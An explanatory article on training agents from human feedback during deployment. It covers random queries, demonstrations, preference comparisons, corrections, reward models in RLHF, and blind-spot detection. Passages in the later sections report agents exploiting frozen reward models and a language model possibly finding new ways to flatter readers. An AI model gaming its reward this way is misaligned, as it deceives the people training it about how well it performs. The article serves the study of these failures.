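# Learning from human corrections while an agent is deployed

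## Ways of asking a person for feedback on an agent

Learning from human corrections trains an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, while it is doing its job. A person watches the agent and steps in when it does something wrong. Both the interruptions and the stretches in which the person lets the agent carry on become training data. This is one of several methods in which people teach a machine what they want by showing, rating or comparing behaviour. Researchers use these methods when they cannot write the goal down completely in advance. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that arrives pre-trained but still has to learn where its new owners want things put away.

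*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives a smaller household example that helps show how the methods differ. A robot has to push a box to a destination as quickly as it can. Its designers modelled the time each move takes but overlooked the rug on the quickest route, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it. The robot has done well by the only measure its designers gave it, but its owner objects to the dirty rug.

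The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' version, the floor is a grid of 15 by 15 cells, and a state consists of the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface in its cell. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as moving to a neighbouring cell. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions the agent passes through, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. *Reward* is a number that scores each step. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

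Suppose the route over the rug takes 12 moves, three of which push the box across the wool, and the way round takes 16. The robot loses one point per move, so the totals are −12 and −16, and it goes over the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues set the penalty for severe damage at 10 per action, so those three moves do 30 units of harm. The robot's total doesn't include this harm, so the robot has to learn about it from the owner's feedback.

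### Four forms of feedback

The owner could supply it in several ways. They differ most in who decides which situations the feedback is about.

| Form | Who chooses the states | Who chooses the actions | What the person does | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random query | A random draw | The draw, or the agent's policy | Judges one action in one state | A label or penalty for that state and action |
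| Demonstration | The person, by acting | The person | Performs the whole task | The person's actions along one route |
| Preference comparison | The agent, by acting; software then selects segments | The agent | Watches two segments and picks the better one | One judgement about the pair |
| Correction | The agent, by acting, until the person redirects it | The agent, except where the person steps in | Watches throughout, stops bad actions and supplies others | A label for every monitored step, plus an alternative action at each interruption |

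For a random query, software draws a state and an action from the full list. For example, the robot is in column 3, row 9, pushing the box on the rug, and is about to move left. The owner replies with the exact penalty, which is 0, 5 or 10 in the box task. Saisubramanian and colleagues also tried a simpler variant, *approval*, in which the person only accepts or rejects the action. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn in a simulator and then make mistakes in the real world. In their version, software draws only the state, and the person judges whether the action the agent's policy would take there is acceptable.

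In a demonstration, the owner takes the controls and steers the box around the rug from start to finish while the robot records. This gives the robot a complete example but no direct verdict on its own behaviour. Both groups of researchers therefore had the agent compare the person's action in each state with the one its own policy would have chosen, and treat every difference as a possible fault. Such an *action mismatch* is weak evidence, because the owner may pass a table on the left where the robot would have passed it on the right, and neither is wrong. Demonstrating also takes skill, which a person may lack and still give useful feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

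Preference comparisons require much less skill. The owner watches two short recordings of the robot, one in which it drives over the rug and one in which it goes around, and picks the second. The owner does not have to know how to drive the robot, or even describe what it did wrong. But the label shows only that the second clip was better. The reason could be the rug, the robot's speed, or its distance from the furniture, and separating these takes further comparisons. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note how little information each such label carries. Even so, according to Metz and colleagues, pairwise preferences have become so common that many people take "human feedback" to mean only these comparisons.

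When feedback takes the form of corrections, the robot follows its own policy while the owner watches. If it is about to push the box onto the rug, the owner stops it and tells it to go up instead. The robot does so and carries on until the next interruption or until it reaches the goal. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat an interruption as a label that the action was unacceptable, and the absence of one as a label that it was acceptable. A run of sixteen steps with one interruption therefore yields sixteen labels, fifteen of which come from the owner doing nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues' agent infers more from an interruption, marking every action except the owner's substitute as unacceptable in that state. This is a strong assumption, since going down might also have been fine. Corrections also require somebody to watch the whole run, which Saisubramanian and colleagues concede is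 impossible in many settings.

Researchers use the word "correction" in different ways. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use *correction* to mean an interruption together with the alternative that the person supplies. Stepping in, with or without an alternative, is an *intervention*, and a monitored step at which the person does not step in is *silence*. Kaufmann and colleagues instead reserve "correction" for improvements that a person makes after the agent has finished, and call the live kind an intervention. The alternative need not be a command. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) summarises robotics research in which the person pushes the robot itself and the learner treats the push as evidence of what the person wants. The paper adds a form in which the person changes the scene and leaves the robot alone, for example by rolling up the rug.

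### Why random queries are often unrealistic

Ramakrishnan and colleagues dismiss random queries as unrealistic because "a person would not give feedback at randomly chosen states". They present this as common sense and did not test it on people, but there are better reasons to reject random queries.

One problem is that many states that can be written down never occur. In the box task, the cell determines the surface, so choosing each feature separately at random will often put the robot on a rug in a part of the room with a bare floor. The problem is far worse with camera images or the joint angles of a walking robot, because almost every random setting of the pixels or joints is one the agent could never encounter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) does not assume that the system can be put into any state, because in state spaces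 as large as the ones it studies, "random states will not be reachable". Even when a state can occur, the agent still has to be put into it. A simulator can jump to the state, but in a real house somebody would have to carry the robot and the box to column 3, row 9 before the owner could see what the question was about.

The person may also have too little information to judge an action. If a robot beside the rug is about to move left, the owner cannot tell whether it is starting a turn or making the first of several pushes across the wool. Saisubramanian and colleagues raise this difficulty about approval: a single action does not show what the agent is doing overall. In their experiments, they consider only side effects that follow immediately from a state and an action, so every query has a right answer, even if the person finds it hard to give. Where harm builds up over several steps,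 a single action may have no right label. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in a very short clip, and that longer clips of video games were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

Random queries spread questions evenly over the states, including those the agent would never visit by itself. Saisubramanian and colleagues call them an ideal setting, and both groups used them as a baseline for the other forms. They are also easy to ask when a recording or a simulator can show the person the state. Software can also choose states better than chance does. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the robot asks only in "critical states", where an answer would most improve its model of side effects, and it weighs the information each form of feedback would bring against the effort it requires.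 This saves the owner some pointless questions but doesn't make an isolated action easier to judge.

### Independent samples and states along a route

Random queries have a statistical advantage too, and feedback on an acting agent gives it up. Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that training examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. Independence means that knowing one example tells you nothing about the next. Identical distribution means that every example comes from the same source, with the same probabilities. If someone draws states this way, the probability of the whole sample is a plain product:

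$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2)\cdots P(s_n)$$

A trajectory has a different formula. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that the world then moves to state $s'$. The probability of a trajectory is

$$P(s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots, s_n) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{n-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

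Each state now appears in the term for the state after it. If the robot is in column 3, row 9 and moves one cell, it must land in one of four neighbouring cells. An independent draw from all 225 cells would land on one of those four less than 2% of the time. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that this dependence holds for every physical agent, because a body cannot jump between unrelated states.

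A hundred labels from one route can be much less useful than a hundred labels from all over the house. Suppose the rug covers 25 of the 225 cells. Twenty independent draws miss it entirely about one time in ten. A twenty-step run along the far wall always misses it. If the robot repeats the same policy from the same start in a house where nothing else moves, it passes through the same cells again, so the additional labels still don't convey what the owner knows about the rug. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that, in general, when training examples depend on one another, the error measured on them may approach the true error more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or may never approach it.

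The examples are also not identically distributed, because the policy changes as the agent learns. Once the owner has taught the robot to avoid the rug, its route runs through other cells, and the earlier labels describe places it no longer goes. Corrections also change the route directly, since the state after an interruption results from the owner's action, not the robot's. A common remedy is to store past steps and train on random samples of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this only partly solves the problem, because shuffling weakens the link between neighbouring examples, but the store still contains only what a series of changing policies visited.

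Dependence and skew are separate problems. Collecting many runs from varied starting points reduces dependence, because whole runs can be independent of each other even though the steps within each are not. The labels are still concentrated on the cells that the usual routes cross. Whether this skew counts as a bias depends on what the labels are for. Estimating how often the present policy will dirty the rug calls for sampling states in the proportions in which that policy visits them, while finding every place where the robot could go wrong calls for much wider coverage. Ramakrishnan and colleagues needed wider coverage because they aimed to predict an agent's *blind spots*, the states in which its chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one matching real situation, including states that had received no feedback. They note that feedback along a route is biased for this purpose.

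### Where the idea comes from

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing buttons. The agent takes the action for which it predicts the most approval. The trainer does not suggest other actions, and the agent does not update when the trainer gives no signal, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

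After rejecting random queries, Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn to feedback that people give during the task itself, under real conditions, which they consider more natural. They divide this feedback into demonstrations and corrections. They cite Christiano and colleagues for the general idea, but the experiments in that 2017 paper took place entirely in simulators, on Atari video games and simulated robot bodies. People compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and did not stop an agent or tell it what to do instead.

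The 2017 paper supports a narrower claim. People judged the agent's own behaviour and kept judging it as its policy changed, which affected what the agent learned. Ramakrishnan and colleagues added the interruption, the alternative action and the real-world setting, but the real-world setting was still an aspiration in 2018. Their "real world" was a modified version of a simple computer game, and a program stood in for the human observer.

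## Comparing clips of the agent's own behaviour

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too many for people to watch. They had people compare clips from a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and used these comparisons to train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict how highly a person would rate any behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. Because the agent keeps changing, a reward model trained on its clumsy early behaviour may score its later behaviour wrongly. Researchers have been working on this problem ever since.

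### The 2017 method step by step

Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the agent acts in its environment while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward. The second cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person, who chooses between them. The third fits the reward model to these choices and passes the updated model back to the agent. No process waits for the others, so the agent keeps training while the person compares clips.

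The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair. The instructions told raters to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got there, so an Atari clip should not win just because the player has more lives left. This matters because the two clips usually start from different states. Christiano and colleagues reject random states as unreachable in a footnote, and add that the intended policy keeps to a "low-dimensional manifold", a thin slice of the state space. Even a reachable random state would therefore rarely resemble one that a well-trained agent visits.

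The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to each step. To turn these numbers into a prediction about a person's choice, the method adds them up over each clip, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and applies the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

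For example, in one clip the box-pushing robot steers around the rug, and the predicted rewards add up to 2. In the other it cuts across a corner of the rug, and they add up to 1. The predicted probability that the owner prefers the first clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

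Fitting the reward model means making the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The method does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss* over the stored comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( \mu(1)\ln \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\ln \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, $\mu(2)$ is the reverse, and a tie makes both one half. If the owner picks the clip that avoids the rug, the loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the owner picks the other clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and training changes the two sums more.

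People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so the method assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This changes the prediction from 0.73 to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.71$. The effect is small for this pair but large when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower sum by mistake, the loss is about 10 without the assumption and about 3 with it. This limits how much one careless click can distort the reward model.

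Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, normally three, and averaged their outputs. Each model learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, so the models disagreed most where the comparisons gave little information. The software used this disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the person would see, had each model predict which clip the person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

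### What people could teach in a few hours

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure how well it had learned. They often replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score.

| Experiment | Comparisons | Who compared the clips | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
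| Simulated robots | 700 | People | One per task |
| Simulated robots | 350, 700 or 1,400 | A program | Average of five |
| Atari games | 5,500 | People | One per game |
| Atari games | Various amounts, including 3,300 | A program | Average of three |
| Tests with parts of the method removed | 700 for robots, about 5,500 for Atari | A program | Average of five for robots, three for Atari |

Raters took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task with human feedback took them between 30 minutes and 5 hours. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Human answers were usually at least half as useful as the program's, but no more useful. Ant, a four-legged robot, learned better from people than from the program, apparently because the raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

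The Atari games were harder, and human feedback usually did about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat training on the real score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the score only counted completed passes. Christiano and colleagues suspected that an uneven rate of labelling explained some of the shortfall, because a burst of answers at one point in training concentrates the labels in a narrow part of the state space, which the agent then leaves.

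The researchers also used comparisons to teach behaviour for which no score exists. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do consecutive backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and their evidence that the training worked is a video. Each task had only one run with human comparisons, so the results can't support fine distinctions between games. But agents learned from human comparisons in most of the fifteen tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck.

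### Why feedback from the start of training was not enough

In the most important test for learning from an acting agent, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, then let the agent practise against the resulting reward model without further feedback. The agent did poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it could keep up the same volley indefinitely.

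This happened because the states the agent visited changed during training. An untrained agent moves its paddle at random and loses almost every point. Clips from this period probably showed many missed balls and very few winning shots, so the reward model could learn from the comparisons that missing is bad but hardly anything about scoring. As the agent improved, it reached long rallies that the labelled clips did not contain, where it maximised a learned reward that captured only part of the true score.

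In the full method, raters kept comparing clips as the agent learned. On Atari, the first 500 comparisons used clips from a random policy. The other 5,000 were made during training, at a rate that fell to about half its initial value after five million frames. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so old clips could not outweigh new ones. When the agent found a way to collect predicted reward without playing well, a rater would soon see it and prefer a different clip.

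### Reward models that stop learning

Even feedback from a whole training run may not produce a reward model that works without further updates. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In none of the nine games did the new agents do significantly better than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning, although starting with a finished reward model should have made the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the frozen model overrated.

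In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used this result to argue for feedback throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues had found persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. With live feedback, the score sometimes dropped temporarily, then recovered once the annotator had labelled the bad behaviour. But Leike and colleagues also pointed out that the person can only react to something the agent has already done. This is harmless in a simulator, but a cooking robot that tries a poisonous ingredient has done the damage before anyone can compare two clips of it. Leike and colleagues therefore wanted reward models that are also accurate in states the agent has never visited.

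A reward model that trained one agent well can fail to train a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a simulated running robot and program-generated comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of feedback, from one million to eight million steps in total. With more practice, the original agent improved, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model did worse. With eight million steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model had overfitted to competent behaviour and gave poor guidance to a beginner that was still falling over.

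The same trend did not appear in small grid worlds, so it may depend on the task. In one of those worlds, the reward came from staying in one of two rooms, and the original agents rarely left it. A single reward model sometimes gave falsely high rewards to states in the other room, and some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors enough that every new agent did at least as well as the original one.

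### Choosing clips from what the agent does now

In the meantime, other researchers had made training more efficient by keeping a large store of the agent's past experience and reusing it, and they also drew clips for comparison from this store. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed a drawback of this. The agent had to cross a square to reach a goal, and the researchers plotted the clips the software chose against the places the current policy was visiting. Most of the clips came from elsewhere, whether the software chose them at random or by disagreement between reward models. The answers about these clips may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent, which no longer went to those places.

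Ibarz and colleagues stopped choosing clips by disagreement between reward models because it did no better than random selection and slowed training. Part of the explanation for the poor results is that reward models disagree most about unfamiliar behaviour, and in a large store of old experience, much of that behaviour is something the agent no longer does.

Hu and colleagues chose clips only from the most recent trajectories, the last ten in most tasks. They also trained the agent more often on recent experience and cut the labelled clips into extra training examples. On all six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, their agent learned more from the same number of comparisons than agents trained with two leading methods, though a program made all of the comparisons. Drawing even 20% of the clips from all stored trajectories made the results worse. The 2017 method didn't have the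 problem of outdated clips because it took its clips from the current policy.

These findings show that clips of what the agent does now are the most useful for improving that agent, but those of McKinney and colleagues show that a reward model trained mainly on such clips may be useless for training another one. Both can be true because, as with any feedback along a route, the coverage needed depends on what the labels are for. A reward model that is accurate only along one robot's usual routes is good enough for that robot, as long as it stays on them.

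### Reweighting old comparisons

The problem took a new form with language models. In the usual procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, people choose the better response in each pair, and a reward model learns from their choices. The language model then trains against that reward model, often with no further human feedback. The prompts correspond to states and the responses to actions. During this training, the model's responses drift away from those that people judged, even though the prompts stay the same.

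Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out why collecting more comparisons at the start does not solve this. Let $\pi^1$ be the policy that wrote the labelled responses and $\pi^i$ the policy later in training. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model parameters that best predict people's choices between responses from $\pi^1$, and $\theta^*$ those that best predict their choices between responses from $\pi^i$. If $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$ is the average loss on responses from the later policy, then

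$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

Even unlimited comparisons of $\pi^1$'s responses lead to $\theta^\circ$, so collecting more of them doesn't close the gap. This assumes that the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, so it fits some cases at the expense of others. There would be no gap if the model could match human judgement perfectly, but no existing model can.

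Their remedy reuses the old comparisons with new weights. Write $s$ for the prompt, $a_w$ for the response the person preferred and $a_l$ for the one they rejected. Each comparison then counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is to write that pair:

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi^1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l \mid s)}$$

If the current policy has become twice as likely to write the preferred response and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times; if those likelihoods have instead fallen to a half and a third, it counts one sixth. Training the reward model this way gives the most weight to the old responses that most resemble what the policy writes now, and requires no new labels.

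In a test on summarising online posts with a language model of about a billion parameters, the model's summaries beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after two rounds of reweighting. These figures are averages over three runs, and a larger reward model judged the summaries in place of people. The reweighting may account for only part of the improvement. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. A weight of 6 becomes 1.002, and a weight of a million becomes only 1.014. They also changed the penalty that normally keeps the language model close to its starting point, so that it kept the model close to its most recent version. In a single-run test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which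 reached 71.7%.

Reweighting is also limited to judgements people have already made. If the language model learns a new way of flattering the reader that appears in no labelled response, there is no old comparison to weight more heavily.

### Collecting new comparisons as the model changes

The more direct solution is to keep collecting new comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes simulations in which the reward model and the language model were retrained over several rounds, with new comparisons in each. The gap between predicted and true reward shrank with each round, mostly in the first three, but never closed completely. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice, although it limited how far the model could improve.

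Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both models far more often. Their nine-billion-parameter language model answered prompts in batches of 64. After each batch, they updated the reward model and then the language model, so the next comparisons always used responses from the latest version. They also estimated how uncertain the reward model was and used this to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched the usual procedure with 200,000.

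That tenfold saving doesn't measure the value of fresh comparisons alone, because Asghari and colleagues changed several things at once. For example, they added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped the sudden collapses that had spoiled earlier attempts at continuous updating. The labels came from a simulator built on a much larger reward model that had learned from real human choices. Still, the result is more favourable to selection by uncertainty than the Atari experiments were. Here the software compared new responses from the current model, so uncertain cases were also relevant.

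*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes updating the reward model from the language model's new responses without asking people about them. At each step, the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the reward model trains on the contrasts within the group and then scores the responses. This may keep the reward model's scores consistent as the responses change, but it can't reveal an objection that people have never expressed.

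### Learning from clips without a reward model

If an outdated reward model causes so much trouble, one option is to do without it. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train the policy directly on preferences between segments. A reference policy, which is a recent copy of the agent, acts for a while, and software cuts its trajectories into short segments and pairs them at random. The method then estimates how much better one segment is from how consistently people prefer it. If a fraction $p$ of the answers favour the first segment, the estimated difference in value is

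$$D = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This calculation inverts the Bradley-Terry formula. If 37 of 50 answers favour the first segment, the difference is $\ln(37/13)$, or about 1.05. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segment more likely. It weights each pair by how probable its actions are under the policy being trained, much as it would when reweighting old comparisons. After a set number of updates, the improved agent becomes the new reference policy and the process starts again.

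Segment length involves a trade-off. Assmus and colleagues assume that a person judges both what happens in a segment and how well things are likely to go afterwards. If the segment is very short, the judgement depends almost entirely on the person's guess about the future. Longer segments reduce the influence of that guess, but the person sees fewer of them in the same viewing time, so the estimates are noisier. In a simulated running task, the best length grew with viewing time, as their theory predicted.

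On three simulated robots, at least one of the three segment lengths tested beat every competing method on the longest tasks. None of the competing methods used a reward model either, so the comparison does not show that removing it is an advantage. Asghari and colleagues tried other methods without a reward model when training language models and could not make them competitive.

The main obstacle is the number of answers required. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs preferences throughout training, and their simulated judge answered 50 times for each pair. In their running task, which cuts 1,000-step trajectories into 50-step segments, the agent's 100 updates would use about 4.5 million answers. Christiano and colleagues had trained a similar running robot with 700 answers, because a reward model trained on those answers could score millions of steps that nobody watched.

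## Corrections, demonstrations and random states in the blind-spot experiments

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used feedback to train a model to predict where an agent will make mistakes it cannot notice, which is a narrower task than a reward model's. They gave the same agent corrections, demonstrations and feedback on random states, and measured what it learned from each. Feedback on random states produced by far the most accurate predictions. Whether corrections beat demonstrations depended on how strict the observer was and on how the researchers measured success.

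### Different situations that look alike to the agent

The agent learns its policy in an incomplete simulator. In the study's main example, a driving simulator contains no emergency vehicles. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, an account from the laboratory where Ramakrishnan was a student, adds that the car sees an ambulance as a big white car. When the ambulance switches on its siren, the car drives on instead of pulling over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because no ambulances appear there.

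Write $s_{real}$ for the full state of the real world and $s_{sim}$ for the agent's version of it, which lacks the missing feature. Several real states can correspond to one $s_{sim}$. The policy learned in the simulator, $\pi_{sim}$, picks a single action for all of them. Let $A(s,a)$ be 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$ and 1 if it is not. Then $s_{sim}$ is a *blind spot* if

$$\exists\, s_{real} \mapsto s_{sim} \;\text{ such that }\; A\big(s_{real},\, \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})\big) = 1$$

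A state is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look the same to the agent. Suppose the car perceives a large white vehicle close behind and keeps driving. That is fine if the vehicle is a van, but unacceptable if it is an ambulance with its siren on. The state is therefore a blind spot, even if 99 out of 100 such vehicles are vans.

Correcting the policy would not solve this problem, because the policy can attach only one action to each $s_{sim}$. A car that learned to pull over for the ambulance would also pull over for every white van. Ramakrishnan and colleagues left the policy unchanged and trained a separate model to predict blind spots, so that the agent could ask for help when it reached one. Another reason for this choice, given in the follow-up paper *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues,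 2019), is that finding where a policy fails can take much less data than learning the right policy.

The approach assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent does have. Ambulances tend to be large, for example, so trouble with a few large vehicles is a reason to be careful around others. If ambulances looked to the car like a random selection of ordinary traffic, labels on some states would not help predict the labels on others. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. In the 2019 paper's example, a crude feature that picks out 30% of ambulances would still let the car hand over control in those cases.

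### Two kinds of noise and a skewed sample

The observer judges the real state, but the agent can only record the judgement under the state it perceives. If a car that cannot tell vans from ambulances drives past nine vans and one ambulance, it collects nine "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable" label for the same perceived state. The labels contradict each other even though the observer made no mistake. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this *state-representation noise*.

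One "unacceptable" label proves that the state is a blind spot, because the definition requires only one bad case, but no number of "acceptable" labels can prove that a state is safe, since the next vehicle might be an ambulance. If one large white vehicle in ten is an ambulance, the chance of meeting ten in a row that are not is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and the chance of meeting thirty is still 4%. These figures assume independent encounters, and a car that drives the same road at the same hour may go much longer without meeting an ambulance.

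Unlike state-representation noise, which hides blind spots, *action-mismatch noise* creates false ones. When the agent only compares its own action with the observer's, it labels every difference "unacceptable", even where both actions are fine.

The study compares five ways of collecting labels. In each, the feedback comes from an *oracle*, here a program with access to the full real state.

| Condition | Source of the states | Source of the label | State-representation noise | Action-mismatch noise | Biased sample |
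|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-acceptable (R-A) | Random draw | The oracle judges the agent's action | Yes | No | No |
| Random-action mismatch (R-AM) | Random draw | The agent compares actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demo-acceptable (D-A) | The oracle's route | The agent compares actions, then the oracle reviews every mismatch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demo-action mismatch (D-AM) | The oracle's route | The agent compares actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
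| Corrections (C) | The agent's route, which the oracle redirects | The oracle interrupts unacceptable actions | Yes | No | Yes |

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues included D-A as a control to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the route, as they explain in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), a longer version of the study. D-A's labels are as reliable as those from corrections, so any difference in their results must come from the states they cover.

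### Turning contradictory labels into predictions

The agent has to decide whether a situation is safe when its labels disagree. A majority vote is a poor way to do this. If the car's action was fine nine times out of ten, the agent would mark the situation safe and discard the one label that shows it isn't.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, now a standard tool for combining the answers of crowdworkers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, to estimate how often observers make errors when nobody knows the true answer. In the blind-spot study, it estimates three quantities: the share of states that are blind spots, $\alpha$; the probability that a blind spot receives an "acceptable" label, $\psi$; and the same probability for a safe state, $\phi$. For a state with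 $g$ acceptable and $b$ unacceptable labels, the probability that it is a blind spot is then

$$P = \frac{\alpha\,\psi^{g}(1-\psi)^{b}}{\alpha\,\psi^{g}(1-\psi)^{b} + (1-\alpha)\,\phi^{g}(1-\phi)^{b}}$$

The algorithm starts with a rough guess for each state, uses the guesses to estimate the three quantities, improves the guesses by putting those estimates into the formula, and repeats until the values stop changing. With corrections, the researchers could fix $\phi$ at 1, because a safe state never receives an unacceptable label. A single unacceptable label then makes the second term in the denominator zero, so $P$ equals 1.

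Here is a small example, with made-up labels for four situations:

| What the car perceives | Acceptable labels | Unacceptable labels | Starting guess | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large white vehicle behind | 7 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Large white vehicle alongside | 6 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Small red car behind | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Large yellow vehicle behind | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

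The starting guess is the fraction of unacceptable labels. The average of the four guesses gives $\alpha = 0.7/4 = 0.175$. To estimate $\psi$, the algorithm weights each situation's labels by its guess:

$$\psi = \frac{0.3 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 6}{0.3 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 10} = 0.64$$

For the yellow vehicle, the formula then gives $0.175 \times 0.64^2 / (0.175 \times 0.64^2 + 0.825)$, or 0.08. The estimates rise in later rounds because two of the four situations are now certain blind spots, and they settle at about $\alpha = 0.61$ and $\psi = 0.67$. A blind spot would be labelled acceptable twice in a row about 45% of the time, so two acceptable labels are weak evidence, and the yellow vehicle's probability of being a blind spot ends at 0.41. The small red car has ten acceptable labels, which lower its probability to 0.03. A majority vote would have labelled all four situations safe.

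Demonstrations are harder to interpret because safe states also receive unacceptable labels, so the algorithm has to estimate $\phi$ as well. On random states with action mismatches, Dawid-Skene did much better than a majority vote, which classified most states as safe. With demonstrations and a forgiving oracle, Dawid-Skene did only as well as the majority vote.

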